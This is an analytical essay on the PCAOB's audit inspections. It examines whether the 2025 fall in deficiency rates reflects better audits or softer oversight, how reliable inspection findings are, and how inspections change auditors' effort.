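The PCAOB was under pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. Williams left in July 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, and Botic became acting chair. The SEC then replaced every board member except Botic. Logothetis became chair in February 2026, when Mark Calabria and Steven Laughton also joined the board, and a fifth member, Hauptman, joined in August. According to Kramer, the SEC also cut the PCAOB's budget and required it to reduce its staff substantially. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that the PCAOB was considering deep cuts.

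Enforcement also slowed in 2025, when the PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions, 27% fewer than in 2024 and the lowest number since 2021, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. This is consistent with a less assertive regulator, but enforcement cases often concern audits from years earlier, and the number of inspections at the Big Four did not fall.

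Kramer's more specific evidence is the dates on the inspection reports. In the previous cycle, the Big Four's reports were all dated the same day in February 2025. This time, Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated May 21, 2026, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. The PCAOB (2026) published all four on August 13. Kramer doubts that new board members would need nine more weeks to prepare to approve EY's report after approving two others. He suspects that PwC and EY were disputing findings, and that the board or the SEC removed some of them.

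An SEC review is the less likely of the two explanations, as Kramer concludes. The PCAOB normally publishes a redacted report while the SEC reviews a finding, and it published none for these firms. A review is even less likely in EY's case because the PCAOB published EY's report 22 days after the date on it, before the end of the 30 days a firm has to request a review.

The board could have removed findings without leaving any such trace. But if the later dates were a sign of successful disputes, the firms with later reports should have had lower deficiency rates, and the difference was small. PwC and EY, whose reports came later, had a combined rate of 7%, compared with 9% for Deloitte and KPMG. Deloitte and EY each had three deficient audits. This comparison doesn't settle much, because Deloitte and KPMG may also have disputed findings and won more quickly.

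The fall came before the new board took office, which is a better reason to doubt that the board caused it. On September 25, 2025, Botic told an investor group that preliminary results for the six largest firms were already better than those for 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). Six days later, EY predicted a rate below 10%, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). Logothetis took office four months after that.

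A rate below 10% means no more than six deficient audits out of 64. If EY based its forecast on the possible deficiencies that inspectors had raised by then, later intervention removed at most about three audits from its list. By Fisher's test, a fall from 18 deficient audits to six would still have only a 1 in 170 chance of occurring if the underlying rate had not changed. However, EY may have been counting on winning some disputes when it made the forecast.

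The timing does not rule out leniency by the old leadership or the staff. Williams had left before both announcements, and inspectors had spent months working for an agency that Congress might abolish. Some may have let borderline cases go. Nobody has published evidence that they did, and Kramer admits that his theory requires "piling one speculation on top of another".

Kramer also raises a conflict of interest. Logothetis and his chief of staff used to work at EY, the firm whose results improved most, and so did the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on requests to review findings. Kramer wants the PCAOB and the SEC to confirm that these officials stayed out of decisions about EY. That would be an easy way to remove one ground for suspicion, but neither body had commented when he wrote.

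### What the firms and the PCAOB's staff say

EY attributes its 2025 inspection results directly to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Richard Jackson, a technology chief at the firm, told CFO Dive that EY had standardised and simplified its audit process, cut unnecessary steps so that teams could concentrate on the main risks, and spent more on training and pay. Generative AI was not a cause, since EY introduced it only in 2026, after finishing the inspected audits. The investment programme began in 2024, and the 2025 inspections mostly covered accounts for that year, so the timing is plausible if the changes reached audit teams quickly.

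EY's detailed findings are consistent with this account. Citations of the ICFR standard fell from 54 to 4, and audits with a revenue deficiency fell from 9 of 44 reviewed to 1 of 42. Inspectors had criticised the same few failings at EY for years, and a firm can correct a repeated failing quickly by changing its firm-wide procedures. But citations of the ICFR standard would also have fallen if inspectors had become more willing to accept thin testing of controls.

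The other firms have said less. Deloitte credits a "human-led, AI-powered approach" and its commitment to quality, an explanation that would fit almost any result. None of the explanations includes a comparison that could test it, such as one between the results of EY teams that adopted the new process early and those that adopted it late. EY could probably make that comparison from its own internal inspections.

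PCAOB staff said in March 2025 that the reasons for the 2024 improvement included on-site work, training, supervision and stronger national offices, which advise audit teams on difficult questions. Firms had made many of these changes in 2023, and the benefits could have continued into 2025. The regulator gave no explanation for the much larger fall in 2025, and Kramer complained in his post that it had been "strangely silent". Jha reports that in the October staff report, published after Kramer's post, Logothetis said only that the PCAOB was "working to identify the factors that produced these results".

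The deficiency rate at smaller US firms inspected yearly fell from 52% to 18%, a slightly larger proportional drop than the Big Four's. Across all firms outside the largest six, it fell from roughly 45% to 30%. EY's billion dollars can't explain these falls, and neither can Kramer's main suspicion, that the regulator went easy on the largest and most politically influential firms. Only a year earlier, Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) had described eight of these mid-sized firms as still struggling.

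A general loosening of inspections or a general recovery from the pandemic would explain the 2025 fall more easily, but neither fits the foreign members of the global networks well. The same regulator inspects them, and many presumably use their network's methods, yet their deficiency rate rose from 24% to 26%. The regulator inspects a different set of foreign firms each year, which may be hiding an improvement. If not, the cause of the fall mostly affected American firms.

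### Separating better audits from softer inspections

The published rate combines several quantities that outsiders never see separately. Roughly,

published rate = share of audits with a gap in the areas reviewed × share of those that inspectors write up × share that survive the firm's objections

Suppose that in 2024 a quarter of the inspected audits had such a gap, inspectors wrote up 90% of those, and 90% of the write-ups survived. The published rate would be 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 20%. If the share with a gap then fell to 14% and the other two shares to 75% each, the published rate would be 0.14 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 8%. The audits would have improved a good deal, but the published rate would overstate the improvement because the inspectors and the board had both become a little more lenient. Better audits alone or leniency alone could also produce the same 8%. More years of the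 same statistic would not help, because each new rate would have the same ambiguity.

The PCAOB could measure how much of the fall came from more lenient inspection by having inspectors re-grade old files without knowing the original results. It could mix 30 Big Four audits that it found deficient in 2024, without any later repairs, with audits that passed. If leniency explained the whole fall from 20% to 8%, only about 40% of the deficient audits, or 12 of the 30, would fail again. If inspectors still applied the same standard, most should fail. Some would pass even then because two inspectors can disagree about the same file, so the PCAOB would first need to measure how often that happens, perhaps by having two teams separately grade some current files. The test would be easier to run before the planned redesign of inspections changes what inspectors are used to looking for.

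The third share in the formula can be counted. For each year, the PCAOB could publish how many audits had a possible Part I.A deficiency in a comment form, how many remained in the draft report, and how many in the final one. If 50 Big Four audits had been listed in the drafts in 2025 and only 20 in the final reports, Kramer would be right. If only 22 had been in the drafts, he would be wrong about the board, though the inspectors could still have become more lenient before they wrote anything down.

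The staff's March 2025 estimates for 2024, made under the previous board, included audits with comment forms that might still lead to a finding. The later figures are only slightly lower, at 38% instead of 39% for all firms and 53% instead of 56% for US firms inspected every three years. Few findings seem to have disappeared between the estimate and the final result, although the estimates covered some audits whose inspection reports were already final. The PCAOB could make the same comparison for 2025 by publishing the preliminary figures that Botic had in September.

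The law may prevent fuller disclosure. Kramer notes that it makes firms' responses to draft reports confidential, and that the PCAOB and the SEC might be unable to explain themselves even if they wanted to. Totals that don't identify any firm or client might be easier to release. Kramer also thinks Congress could obtain the documents, because the confidentiality rule has an exception for public proceedings.

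Restatements could help show whether audits improved, because inspectors don't decide them. If audits did improve, fewer companies should later have to correct materially wrong accounts. But restatements are rare and slow to appear. According to the Center for Audit Quality, inspections led to only one among the 312 audits reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025. That is too few to measure a change within the inspected sample, so the count would have to cover the whole market. If better auditing cut the share of companies that eventually restate from 4% to 3%, an 80% chance of detecting the change would require about 4,000 companies in each year, and several years of waiting for the errors to surface.

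## Whether deficient audits turn out worse

Companies are somewhat more likely to correct their accounts later if inspectors found their audits deficient. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, used confidential PCAOB data to follow nearly 4,000 inspected audits. Companies eventually restated their accounts after 15% of the deficient audits and 10% of the others. Most deficient audits were therefore of accounts with no known errors, and most of the known errors were in accounts whose audits had passed inspection.

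### How often an inspection overturns an opinion

The PCAOB's measure of a bad outcome is an incorrect opinion, meaning that the inspection led to a restatement or a changed ICFR opinion. The first two rows of the table come from the Center for Audit Quality's 2021 guide. The other rows are totals of the cases in the PCAOB's reports on Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC and BDO.

| Inspection year | Firms | Audits inspected | Part I.A deficiency | Incorrect opinion | Restatement |
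|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | All inspected yearly | 337 | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| 2019 | All inspected yearly | 366 | 25% | 3% | 1% |
| 2023 | Big Four and BDO | 259 | 84 (32%) | 5 (1.9%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| 2024 | Big Four and BDO | 285 | 68 (24%) | 4 (1.4%) | 2 (0.7%) |
| 2025 | Big Four and BDO | 285 | 30 (11%) | 1 (0.4%) | 1 (0.4%) |

In the three latest years, inspectors found 182 deficient audits at these five firms. Ten of them (5%) had an incorrect opinion. Four of the ten led to a restatement, and the other six involved only the opinion on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR).

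The Big Four had three incorrect opinions in 2023, three in 2024 and none in 2025. In the dispute over the 2025 results, these counts weakly support the view that audits improved. If inspectors had merely started to overlook minor gaps, they should still have found about three serious cases in 2025, and the chance of finding none would be about 5%. If audits had improved across the board, inspectors should have found about one, and the chance of finding none would be about a third. However, more lenient inspections could also lower the count, because inspectors who raise fewer doubts prompt less of the extra work that uncovers errors.

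### Errors the count leaves out

The measured share of incorrect opinions is a lower bound on the true share among inspected audits. An error is usually counted only if inspectors reviewed the area it was in, the auditor's work there looked insufficient, and the firm then did more work and found the error. If the auditor ran a reasonable test and still missed the error, it usually goes uncounted.

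The count also leaves out some publicly known errors. One of the 64 PwC audits that inspectors reviewed in 2025 was of a company that restated its accounts. PwC reissued its report on the accounts and revised its ICFR opinion to include a material weakness. The PCAOB describes the restatement as "unrelated to our review", so it counts no incorrect opinions for PwC that year. It does not disclose whether the error came to light before or after the inspection. Including this audit would double the 2025 total for the five firms.

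Most inspections take place within seven months of the auditor's report, according to the PCAOB's staff update for 2024. But a company may discover an error years later, after the inspection report has come out.

Supporters of the firms interpret the low count differently. An article from NACD, the US association of company directors, cites a Center for Audit Quality analysis of inspections from 2009 to 2022 at US firms inspected yearly. Of 4,668 inspected audits, 1,451 (31%) were deficient, and 37 (0.8%) led to a "Big R" restatement, which corrects a material error. The article concludes that inspections confirmed the firms' opinions "99 percent of the time".

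The word "confirmed" is too strong, because inspectors who pass an audit have not checked that the accounts are right. The figures show only that inspections rarely overturned an opinion.

A rough comparison suggests that inspections may have missed many material errors. Big R restatements ran at about 3% a year from 2005 to 2024, according to PCAOB data quoted by McGowan (2025) in *Audit Insider*. At that rate, about 140 of the 4,668 audits would have involved materially wrong accounts, and inspections would have exposed about a quarter of those errors. The 3% covers the whole market, and clients of the largest firms may restate less often. If their rate were half as high, inspections would have exposed about half of the errors.

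### Careless auditors with clean records

Incorrect opinions are a poor measure of wrong accounts and an even worse measure of careless work, because an opinion is wrong only if the company makes a material error and the auditor misses it. Aobdia likewise points out that most public measures of audit quality cannot distinguish a good audit from a bad one if the company's accounts were right to begin with.

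Suppose again that 4 companies in 100 give their auditor materially wrong accounts. A careful auditor misses a quarter of these, and a negligent one checks nothing. Among 64 audits inspected in a year, the careful auditor would have 0.64 wrong opinions on average and the negligent one 2.56. Suppose also that inspections expose one wrong opinion in four. Inspectors would then expose no wrong opinions by the careful auditor in 85% of years, and none by the negligent auditor in 53%. The negligent auditor's deficiency rate would reveal the problem immediately, because inspectors should find all 64 of its audits deficient.

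Doxey and colleagues argue for judging audits by outcomes across the whole market, so they would not dispute this arithmetic for a single firm. They estimate that the market value lost around announcements of material restatements averages about 2.5 basis points a year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of shares. They also argue that the rarity of restatements, which researchers usually treat as a statistical nuisance, is a sign of good auditing. It could equally be a sign that companies prepare their accounts carefully. Outsiders cannot tell how much credit auditors deserve, because they never see how many errors the accounts contained before the audit.

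In *Audit Quality in a Changing World* (2025), a speech to academics, PCAOB board member Botic included outcomes in his definition of audit quality, along with independence, competence and how auditors carry out the work. But he said that detecting misstatements "cannot be the only factor".

### Findings and later restatements

Aobdia's data avoid some of these problems because they include restatements unrelated to an inspection. The PCAOB gave him the names of the inspected companies, which it never publishes, and told him which audits had findings. He matched these with databases of company accounts and restatements. The final sample contained 3,997 audits for fiscal years 2003 to 2012, and the Big Four performed 64% of them. Inspectors made a finding of the kind now in Part I.A in 27% of the full sample.

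Companies with findings differed from the rest in several ways:

| | Audits with a finding | Audits without a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Company later restated its accounts | 15% | 10% |
| Company reported a very small profit | 17% | 13% |
| Auditor warned that the company might fail | 9% | 5% |

A very small profit is a warning sign because managers who expect a small loss may be tempted to adjust the accounts to show a profit instead. Aobdia counted a profit as very small if it was no more than 3% of the company's assets.

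The third row shows more findings in audits where the auditor issued a going concern opinion, a warning that the company might fail. This surprised Aobdia, because researchers had often treated the opinion as a mark of a tough auditor, since managers dislike it. He suggests that some auditors do less work once they have issued the warning, because it protects them if investors sue. He also notes that failing companies may keep poor records, which would make them harder to audit.

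The link with restatements held in several checks. After Aobdia allowed for the company's size, complexity, growth and other features, audits of accounts the company later restated were still 11 percentage points more likely to have a finding. He also tried to correct for the PCAOB's tendency to inspect risky audits by modeling how inspectors chose from 55,736 audits, and got the same result.

However, some of the association probably arises because findings and restatements can lead to each other. When a finding prompts the firm to do more work and that work uncovers an error, the restatement is not independent evidence that the finding was right. In the figures NACD quotes, restatements of this kind followed 2.5% of deficient audits. If the same was true in Aobdia's sample, only about 12.5% of companies with findings restated for other reasons, which would halve the five-point gap. If a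 company has already announced an error when inspectors arrive, the announcement can also lead to a finding, because inspectors know where to look.

The public measures predicted inspection findings poorly even when Aobdia combined them, explaining between 6% and 15% of the variation depending on how he built the model. An investor who knew a company's restatements, profits and accruals (the gap between its reported earnings and its cash flow) would still have had little idea whether its audit would pass an inspection.

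### Comparison with the firms' own inspections

Large accounting firms also inspect their own completed audits. Aobdia added the confidential results of these internal inspections in the published version of his study, *Do practitioner assessments agree with academic proxies for audit quality?* (2019). He tested 15 academic measures of audit quality against both kinds of inspection.

Three of the 15 measures were significantly related to both kinds of inspection: whether the company restated its accounts, whether its earnings were zero or just above, and how much it paid for the audit. Seven were related to only one kind, and five to neither. If all 15 were useless and independent of one another, on average fewer than one would appear related to each kind of inspection by chance at the usual 5% level, and three would hardly ever appear related to both. The PCAOB and the firms therefore seem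 to recognise some of the same weaknesses.

This evidence is indirect, because two sets of inspectors could both tend to criticise the audits of companies that restate and still disagree about most individual files. One-third of the academic measures had no detectable connection with either kind of inspection, so a study that relies on one of those may not be measuring the auditor's work.

Internal inspections are also flawed as a benchmark because audit teams can often predict them, according to Aobdia and Petacchi in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*. Teams put extra effort into the audits they expect the firm to pick, which makes a good rating more likely. Internal pass rates therefore overstate the quality of the firm's audits as a whole. PCAOB inspections seem harder to anticipate. Aobdia cites a survey in which partners at large firms said they could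 not predict which of their audits the PCAOB would choose, or when.

### How clients and auditors respond

Hilary and Lennox found that clients left audit firms after bad peer reviews. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found no such reaction to the PCAOB's early inspection reports and concluded that clients did not regard the reports as a useful signal of audit quality. One likely reason is that the PCAOB's reports, unlike peer reviews, give the firm no overall grade.

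That result concerns how useful the reports are to clients and does not show that the findings were wrong. It also predates the clearer format the PCAOB introduced in 2020.

Auditors' later behaviour better supports the inspection findings. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that after inspectors reported higher rates of deficiencies in audits of internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), auditors issued more adverse ICFR opinions, and to clients that deserved them.

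### What inspectors miss

Aobdia's percentages also imply that about 64% of restated accounts had audits that passed inspection. In a sample of 3,997 audits, about 1,080 had a finding, and about 160 of those (15%) were followed by a restatement. Of the other 2,920 or so, about 290 were followed by one.

Not all of these were inspectors' mistakes. An auditor can do everything the standards require and still miss an error, and inspectors would be right to pass that audit. Aobdia's definition of a restatement also included corrections less serious than Big R restatements.

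Other cases must be misses, if only because inspectors never reviewed the relevant part of the audit. Aobdia reports that inspectors typically spent about a week on fieldwork for each audit, although they often did more work afterwards at the PCAOB's offices.

Each year, PCAOB inspectors review some areas that they usually skip. These "non-traditional" areas tend to be simpler and more routine. Staff found a deficiency in 14% of them in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, mostly in accruals, debt, equity and expenses. The staff expected all of these deficiencies to appear in Part I.A.

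Suppose that inspectors leave four such areas of an audit unreviewed, and that each has an independent 10% chance of a deficiency. The chance that at least one is deficient is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The real figure is probably lower. A careless team is likely to have deficiencies in several areas at once, so inspectors may have already found one in an area they reviewed. Inspectors may also have chosen those areas because something looked wrong, which would make the unreviewed ones less likely to be deficient. Even so, a low deficiency rate per area can leave many audits with a deficiency that inspectors don't see.

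### Whether two teams would agree

Inspectors cause some misses and false alarms because one team may accept a test that another considers too small. The PCAOB's staff said in 2025 that they were assessing how consistent inspections were, and that inspectors now carried out certain procedures on every inspected audit to make the results more comparable.

The obvious test is to have two teams inspect the same audits without seeing each other's conclusions. Suppose each team reviews the same 100 audits and finds 20 deficient, and 12 audits are on both lists. The teams agree on those 12 and on the 72 that neither lists, or 84 in all. Chance could account for much of this agreement, because two teams that each picked 20 audits at random would agree on 68 on average.

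The overlap also gives an estimate of what both teams missed. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20 deficient audits, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the deficient audits, then its own 20 findings imply a total of

20 / 0.6 ≈ 33

The two teams together found 28 different audits, which leaves about five that neither team found. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population, marking the animals they catch and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch.

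The method assumes that neither team raises false alarms and that one team's chance of finding a deficiency does not depend on whether the other team finds it. Both assumptions are doubtful. A third reviewer could remove false alarms by examining the 16 audits that only one team listed. But some deficiencies are easy for everyone to find, while others are in parts of the file that neither team opens, so the true total would probably be higher than 33. For a fair test, the teams would also have to choose separately which areas to review. Two teams told to read the same revenue papers could agree perfectly and both miss a failure in inventory.

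### Correcting for inspectors' mistakes

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Their standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, also works for audits. It requires two numbers:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly deficient audits in which inspectors find a deficiency.
- **Specificity** is the share of sound audits that inspectors pass. The remaining sound audits are false alarms.

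A deficiency finding is a false alarm if the firm had enough evidence when it signed its opinion. An audit that lacked enough evidence is still deficient, even if the opinion later proves correct.

The observed rate combines the deficient audits that inspectors catch with the sound ones that they wrongly fail:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

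true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula works only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, inspectors are as likely to fail a sound audit as a deficient one, so their findings give no information about which audits are deficient.

For an example, take the audits that the PCAOB picked at random in 2024. Its staff expected about 19% of them to appear in Part I.A. Suppose that sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 95%. The true rate is then

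(0.19 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.55 ≈ 25%

In 1,000 such audits, about 255 would be deficient. Inspectors would catch 153 of them and miss 102. They would also wrongly fail 37 of the 745 sound audits, for a total of 190 findings, or 19% of all audits. About one finding in five would be a false alarm, and about one in eight passed audits would be deficient.

The 60% and the 95% are assumptions that nobody outside the PCAOB can check. The next table shows the true rate that other values would imply if the observed rate stayed at 19%.

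| Sensitivity | Specificity 90% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 48% |
| 60% | 18% | 25% | 32% |
| 80% | 13% | 19% | 24% |

The specificity is probably high, since inspectors are experienced auditors and firms can contest a finding before it becomes final. The same process may lower the sensitivity, since a firm that argues well can sometimes persuade inspectors to drop a valid finding. Inspectors also review only part of each audit, which lowers the sensitivity further. If so, the right-hand side of the table is more realistic, and the published rate is too low for most of the values there.

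Aobdia's restatement data cannot supply the missing numbers, because they show how well a finding picks out accounts that companies later corrected, while inspectors check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence. Inspectors made findings in 36% of the audits that preceded a restatement and passed about 74% of the others. Treated as a sensitivity and a specificity, these figures add up to 1.10, barely better than the 1.00 expected by chance.

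False alarms matter most when the observed rate is low. Deloitte's rate in 2025 was 4.7%. With a specificity of 95%, inspectors would wrongly fail 5% of sound audits, so a firm with no deficient audits could easily have had the same result. The formula gives a true rate slightly below zero, so either the assumed specificity is a little too low or chance played a part. The correction also magnifies sampling error, making the margin of error 1.8 times as wide with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%.

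The correction can also change the apparent trend. With the same sensitivity and specificity in both years, the Big Four's fall from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 becomes a larger fall, from about 27% to 5%. But if inspectors became more lenient in 2025, so that sensitivity dropped to 27% and specificity rose to 99%, the true rate for 2025 would be about 26%, almost the same as the corrected rate for 2024. Leniency could therefore explain the whole fall, but only if inspectors had become less than half as likely to report a deficient audit.

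## How inspection changes what auditors do

Inspectors review about 2% of the audits at the largest US firms, and by the time they find a deficiency, investors have been relying on the audit opinion for months. Fixing the deficient audits alone would achieve little, so most of the value of inspections must come from the other 98%, where auditors may work harder because their work might be inspected.

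### When cutting a corner pays

An auditor who cares only about money gains by skipping a piece of work if

saving > chance of selection × chance of detection × penalty

Suppose an audit test costs $20,000 in staff time, inspectors pick 2% of audits, and they would notice a skipped test in half of those. The expected penalty for skipping the test is then 1% of the cost of a finding, so the firm saves money by skipping it unless a finding costs more than $2 million. Clients reacted little to bad inspection reports in Lennox and Pittman's study, so few findings are likely to cost that much in lost business.

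The calculation is different for the partner in charge, who keeps little of the saving but bears much of the penalty. If skipping the test would add $400 to the partner's bonus, a $40,000 pay cut is enough to make skipping it not worth the risk at the same odds. Many firms do penalise partners financially for findings, according to Botic's May 2026 speech for the PCAOB. Auditors told Johnson, Keune and Winchel that bad inspection results also hurt their chances of promotion, according to DeFond and Lennox.

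Although inspectors are unlikely to pick any one audit, a partner who signs five a year and skips the test on all of them has about a 10% chance of having at least one picked that year and a 40% chance over five years.

The chance of detection depends on where the auditor skimps. Inspectors review revenue in most audits and leases in very few, so omitting a revenue test is much riskier for the partner than omitting a lease test. The formula also implies that halving the number of inspected audits weakens deterrence as much as halving the penalty would. Botic relied on the same point when he argued for continuing to review individual audits, though he admitted that isolating the effect in data might be impossible.

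Past results matter too, because inspectors pay more attention to auditors with a bad record. Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, build this into a model of an audit firm that chooses between high and low effort each year. Leaving out random variation in costs, the firm chooses high effort if

cost of high effort < *q* × (π₀ − π₁) × [θ + δ(V₁ − V₀)]

Here *q* is the chance that inspectors detect and report a deficiency that exists. An audit has a deficiency with probability π₀ if effort is low and π₁ if effort is high. A reported deficiency costs the firm θ immediately. It also gives the firm a bad record at the start of the next year, which raises its expected future costs from V₀ to V₁. The factor δ discounts that increase because it comes later.

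Closer scrutiny of firms with bad records makes a clean record more valuable, which encourages effort. But a firm that already has a clean record faces a lower *q*, so slacking is less risky this year. The model does not determine which effect is larger. Liu and Matsuno propose to estimate this from PCAOB data, using hours worked as a rough measure of effort, but their paper contains no estimates.

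### Auditors who left, and auditors beyond reach

Auditors can avoid inspection by no longer auditing public companies. DeFond and Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small auditors that left the market after the 2002 Act. Those that left had worse records than those that stayed, and their former clients' new auditors were more willing to warn that a company might fail. Such departures can raise average audit quality even if the remaining auditors work no harder. The Act also introduced registration and other new costs at about the same time, so inspections probably did not cause all of the departures.

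The effect on auditors who stayed is harder to measure. Every US firm that audits public companies is open to inspection, so researchers have no similar group of American firms to compare them with. They can make a comparison abroad, because some governments kept PCAOB inspectors out. Lamoreaux (2016) compared US-listed foreign companies whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings about failing clients and reported more material weaknesses, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that refused access may differ in other ways that affect audits, such as how strictly they enforce their own laws, so inspection may not explain the whole gap.

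Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) looked at the same kind of foreign auditor but at clients that are not listed in the US. Those audits also improved, according to Liu and Matsuno's review of the research. This is more surprising, because the PCAOB does not inspect audits of companies with no US listing, so fear of a finding on those audits can't explain the improvement. A more likely reason is that the firms changed their training or methods for all their audits.

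The PCAOB's inspections reached different companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used this staggered start to test whether share prices reacted more to unexpected profits once the new regime applied. Prices did react more, which suggests that investors trusted the reported figures more. The staggered start helps to rule out other causes, since a general change in the market would have affected all the companies at once.

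Inspections may also affect how much companies raise and invest. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) compared changes in companies' financing and investment after the PCAOB inspected their foreign auditors with changes at other companies. Companies raised significantly more outside capital and invested more if their auditor received a clean report, according to a passage that Botic quoted in the PCAOB's *Like a Sentinel Standing Watch, the Financial Statement Auditor Is Indispensable*. This could have happened even if the auditors had not improved. Lenders could have learned from a clean report that an unfamiliar foreign auditor was already competent, and clean reports may also go to auditors whose clients were about to expand anyway.

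### After criticism of internal control audits

For American firms, researchers have had to compare auditors that inspectors criticised heavily with those they criticised less. DeFond and Lennox did this for audits of internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). Auditors issued fewer and fewer adverse ICFR opinions between 2005 and 2009, and the SEC suspected that they were missing weaknesses. Earlier research gave some support to this suspicion, since only 32% of companies that restated their accounts had disclosed a related material weakness in the period of the error. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to focus on whether auditors had enough evidence for these opinions.

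The study covers fiscal years 2010 to 2013. For each inspection report, DeFond and Lennox calculated the share of inspected audits with an ICFR deficiency, then looked at the opinions the firm issued afterwards. They compared each firm with itself in other years and removed changes that affected all firms in the same year. Lasting differences between firms, such as in size or care, therefore can't produce the result.

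A firm at the 10th percentile of deficiency rates had a predicted 2.0% chance of giving a client an adverse opinion, compared with 5.2% for a firm at the 90th percentile. Per 1,000 clients, that is 32 more companies whose investors would learn of a material weakness. Audit fees also rose after heavier criticism, though the increase was statistically significant only at firms inspected every year.

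DeFond and Lennox tested whether auditors issued more adverse opinions just to look tough. They looked at clients whose accounts later proved to be misstated, since such companies should have had a material weakness at the time. After heavier criticism, firms became more likely to give those clients adverse opinions. Looking tough would also have helped them little, because none of the inspection reports in the sample criticised a firm for failing to issue an adverse opinion, and firms that issued more of them did not get better results at the next inspection.

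Selection is a more serious worry. Inspectors pick risky audits, and a firm's clients can become riskier over a few years. If those clients' controls worsen, inspectors could find more deficiencies and the auditor could then issue more adverse opinions without changing how it works. Comparing a firm with itself over time does not remove this problem, because the risk of its clients can change over the same period. The rise in fees doesn't rule it out either, because riskier clients cost more to audit.

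### After a finding, and after a pass

Aobdia followed individual audits in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*. He worked at the PCAOB for two years and had its confidential inspection data for 2003 to 2013 and, from 2008, the hours worked by audit teams at the eight largest firms. According to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018), the PCAOB checked that he revealed nothing confidential but could not block his results.

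In the year after inspectors found a deficiency in an audit, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client than on clients whose audits had not been inspected. Partners' hours rose by 20%. Two years later, the clients restated their accounts less often. Aobdia takes the partners' extra hours as evidence that findings concern more than missing paperwork, since a firm would have little need for its most expensive staff to fix paperwork. Hours also rose on uninspected audits run by the same partner or the same office.

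At the larger firms, a finding also made the client more likely to leave, although Lennox and Pittman had seen no loss of market share after bad public reports. The two results are compatible because the reports don't name the companies, while many clients have contracts that require the auditor to tell them about a finding. Large firms were also more likely to drop a difficult client after a finding. A company that refuses to provide information is hard to audit well, and after a finding the firm may decide that the fee isn't worth the difficulty.

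A pass, by contrast, lowered the quality of the next year's audit and the hours spent on the audit the year after that. Aobdia suggests that auditors may relax because inspectors are less likely to return soon, or may conclude from the pass that they had been doing more than necessary. Firms that specialised in the client's industry did not cut back, perhaps because their clients expect better work than the PCAOB requires.

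Aobdia and Petacchi found much the same with firms' own internal inspections, where teams eased off after a good rating.

Of the inspected audits, 72% passed. If all the audits were the same size, a 3.5% fall in hours on those that passed would cancel the 9% rise on those that failed. Aobdia still thinks the overall effect is positive. Inspections covered only about 50 of roughly 1,000 audits a year at each of the largest firms, so few audits could deteriorate in this way, while the improvements spread to uninspected audits.

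The pass may explain only part of the decline in hours that follows it. Inspectors tend to pick a company in an unusual year, for example just after it has bought a competitor. The auditor needs extra hours that year and fewer in a normal one, so hours would fall even if nobody relaxed after passing. Similarly, if an audit had findings because two people were ill and the team put in too few hours, its hours would recover the next year without any inspection.

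The PCAOB could avoid both problems by comparing the audits it picks at random with those it does not pick. Only chance separates the two groups, so a later difference in hours or restatements would be an effect of the inspection. The PCAOB has randomly picked several hundred of the largest firms' audits since 2018. But this comparison would miss the effect of deterrence, because the auditors whose work was not picked also knew that it might be.

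### Work done for the inspector

Partners who fear a finding can do too much work as well as too little. A partner facing a $40,000 penalty should be willing to pay $400 to avoid a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of a finding. But the staff do most of the work and the client may pay for it, so the partner has reason to order almost any extra procedure that makes a finding less likely, whether or not it helps find errors. Collecting more evidence is also the safe choice because the standards rarely specify how much is enough.

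Members of a PCAOB advisory group complained about such over-auditing in May 2026. Botic saw their complaints as "validation" that the prospect of inspection changes how partners behave. The complaints do support that, but the change could be for the worse. Hours spent on a useless procedure would still count as extra effort in the data and raise the client's fee. The best evidence that some of the added work is useful is still the rise in adverse ICFR opinions on companies that had misstated their accounts.

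Inspectors judge an audit mainly from its file, which gives auditors a reason to spend time on the file at the expense of the audit. An hour explaining a test that already went well may lower the risk of a finding more than an hour on another test. Some of this writing is worthwhile, because an auditor who has to explain a judgment may notice that it is weak, and a manager can then check the reasoning. RSM, a mid-sized firm, asked the PCAOB in May 2026 to concentrate on sound judgment in critical areas and not just "documentation formalities or minor technical departures", according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*. But inspectors can see judgment only if the auditor has documented it.

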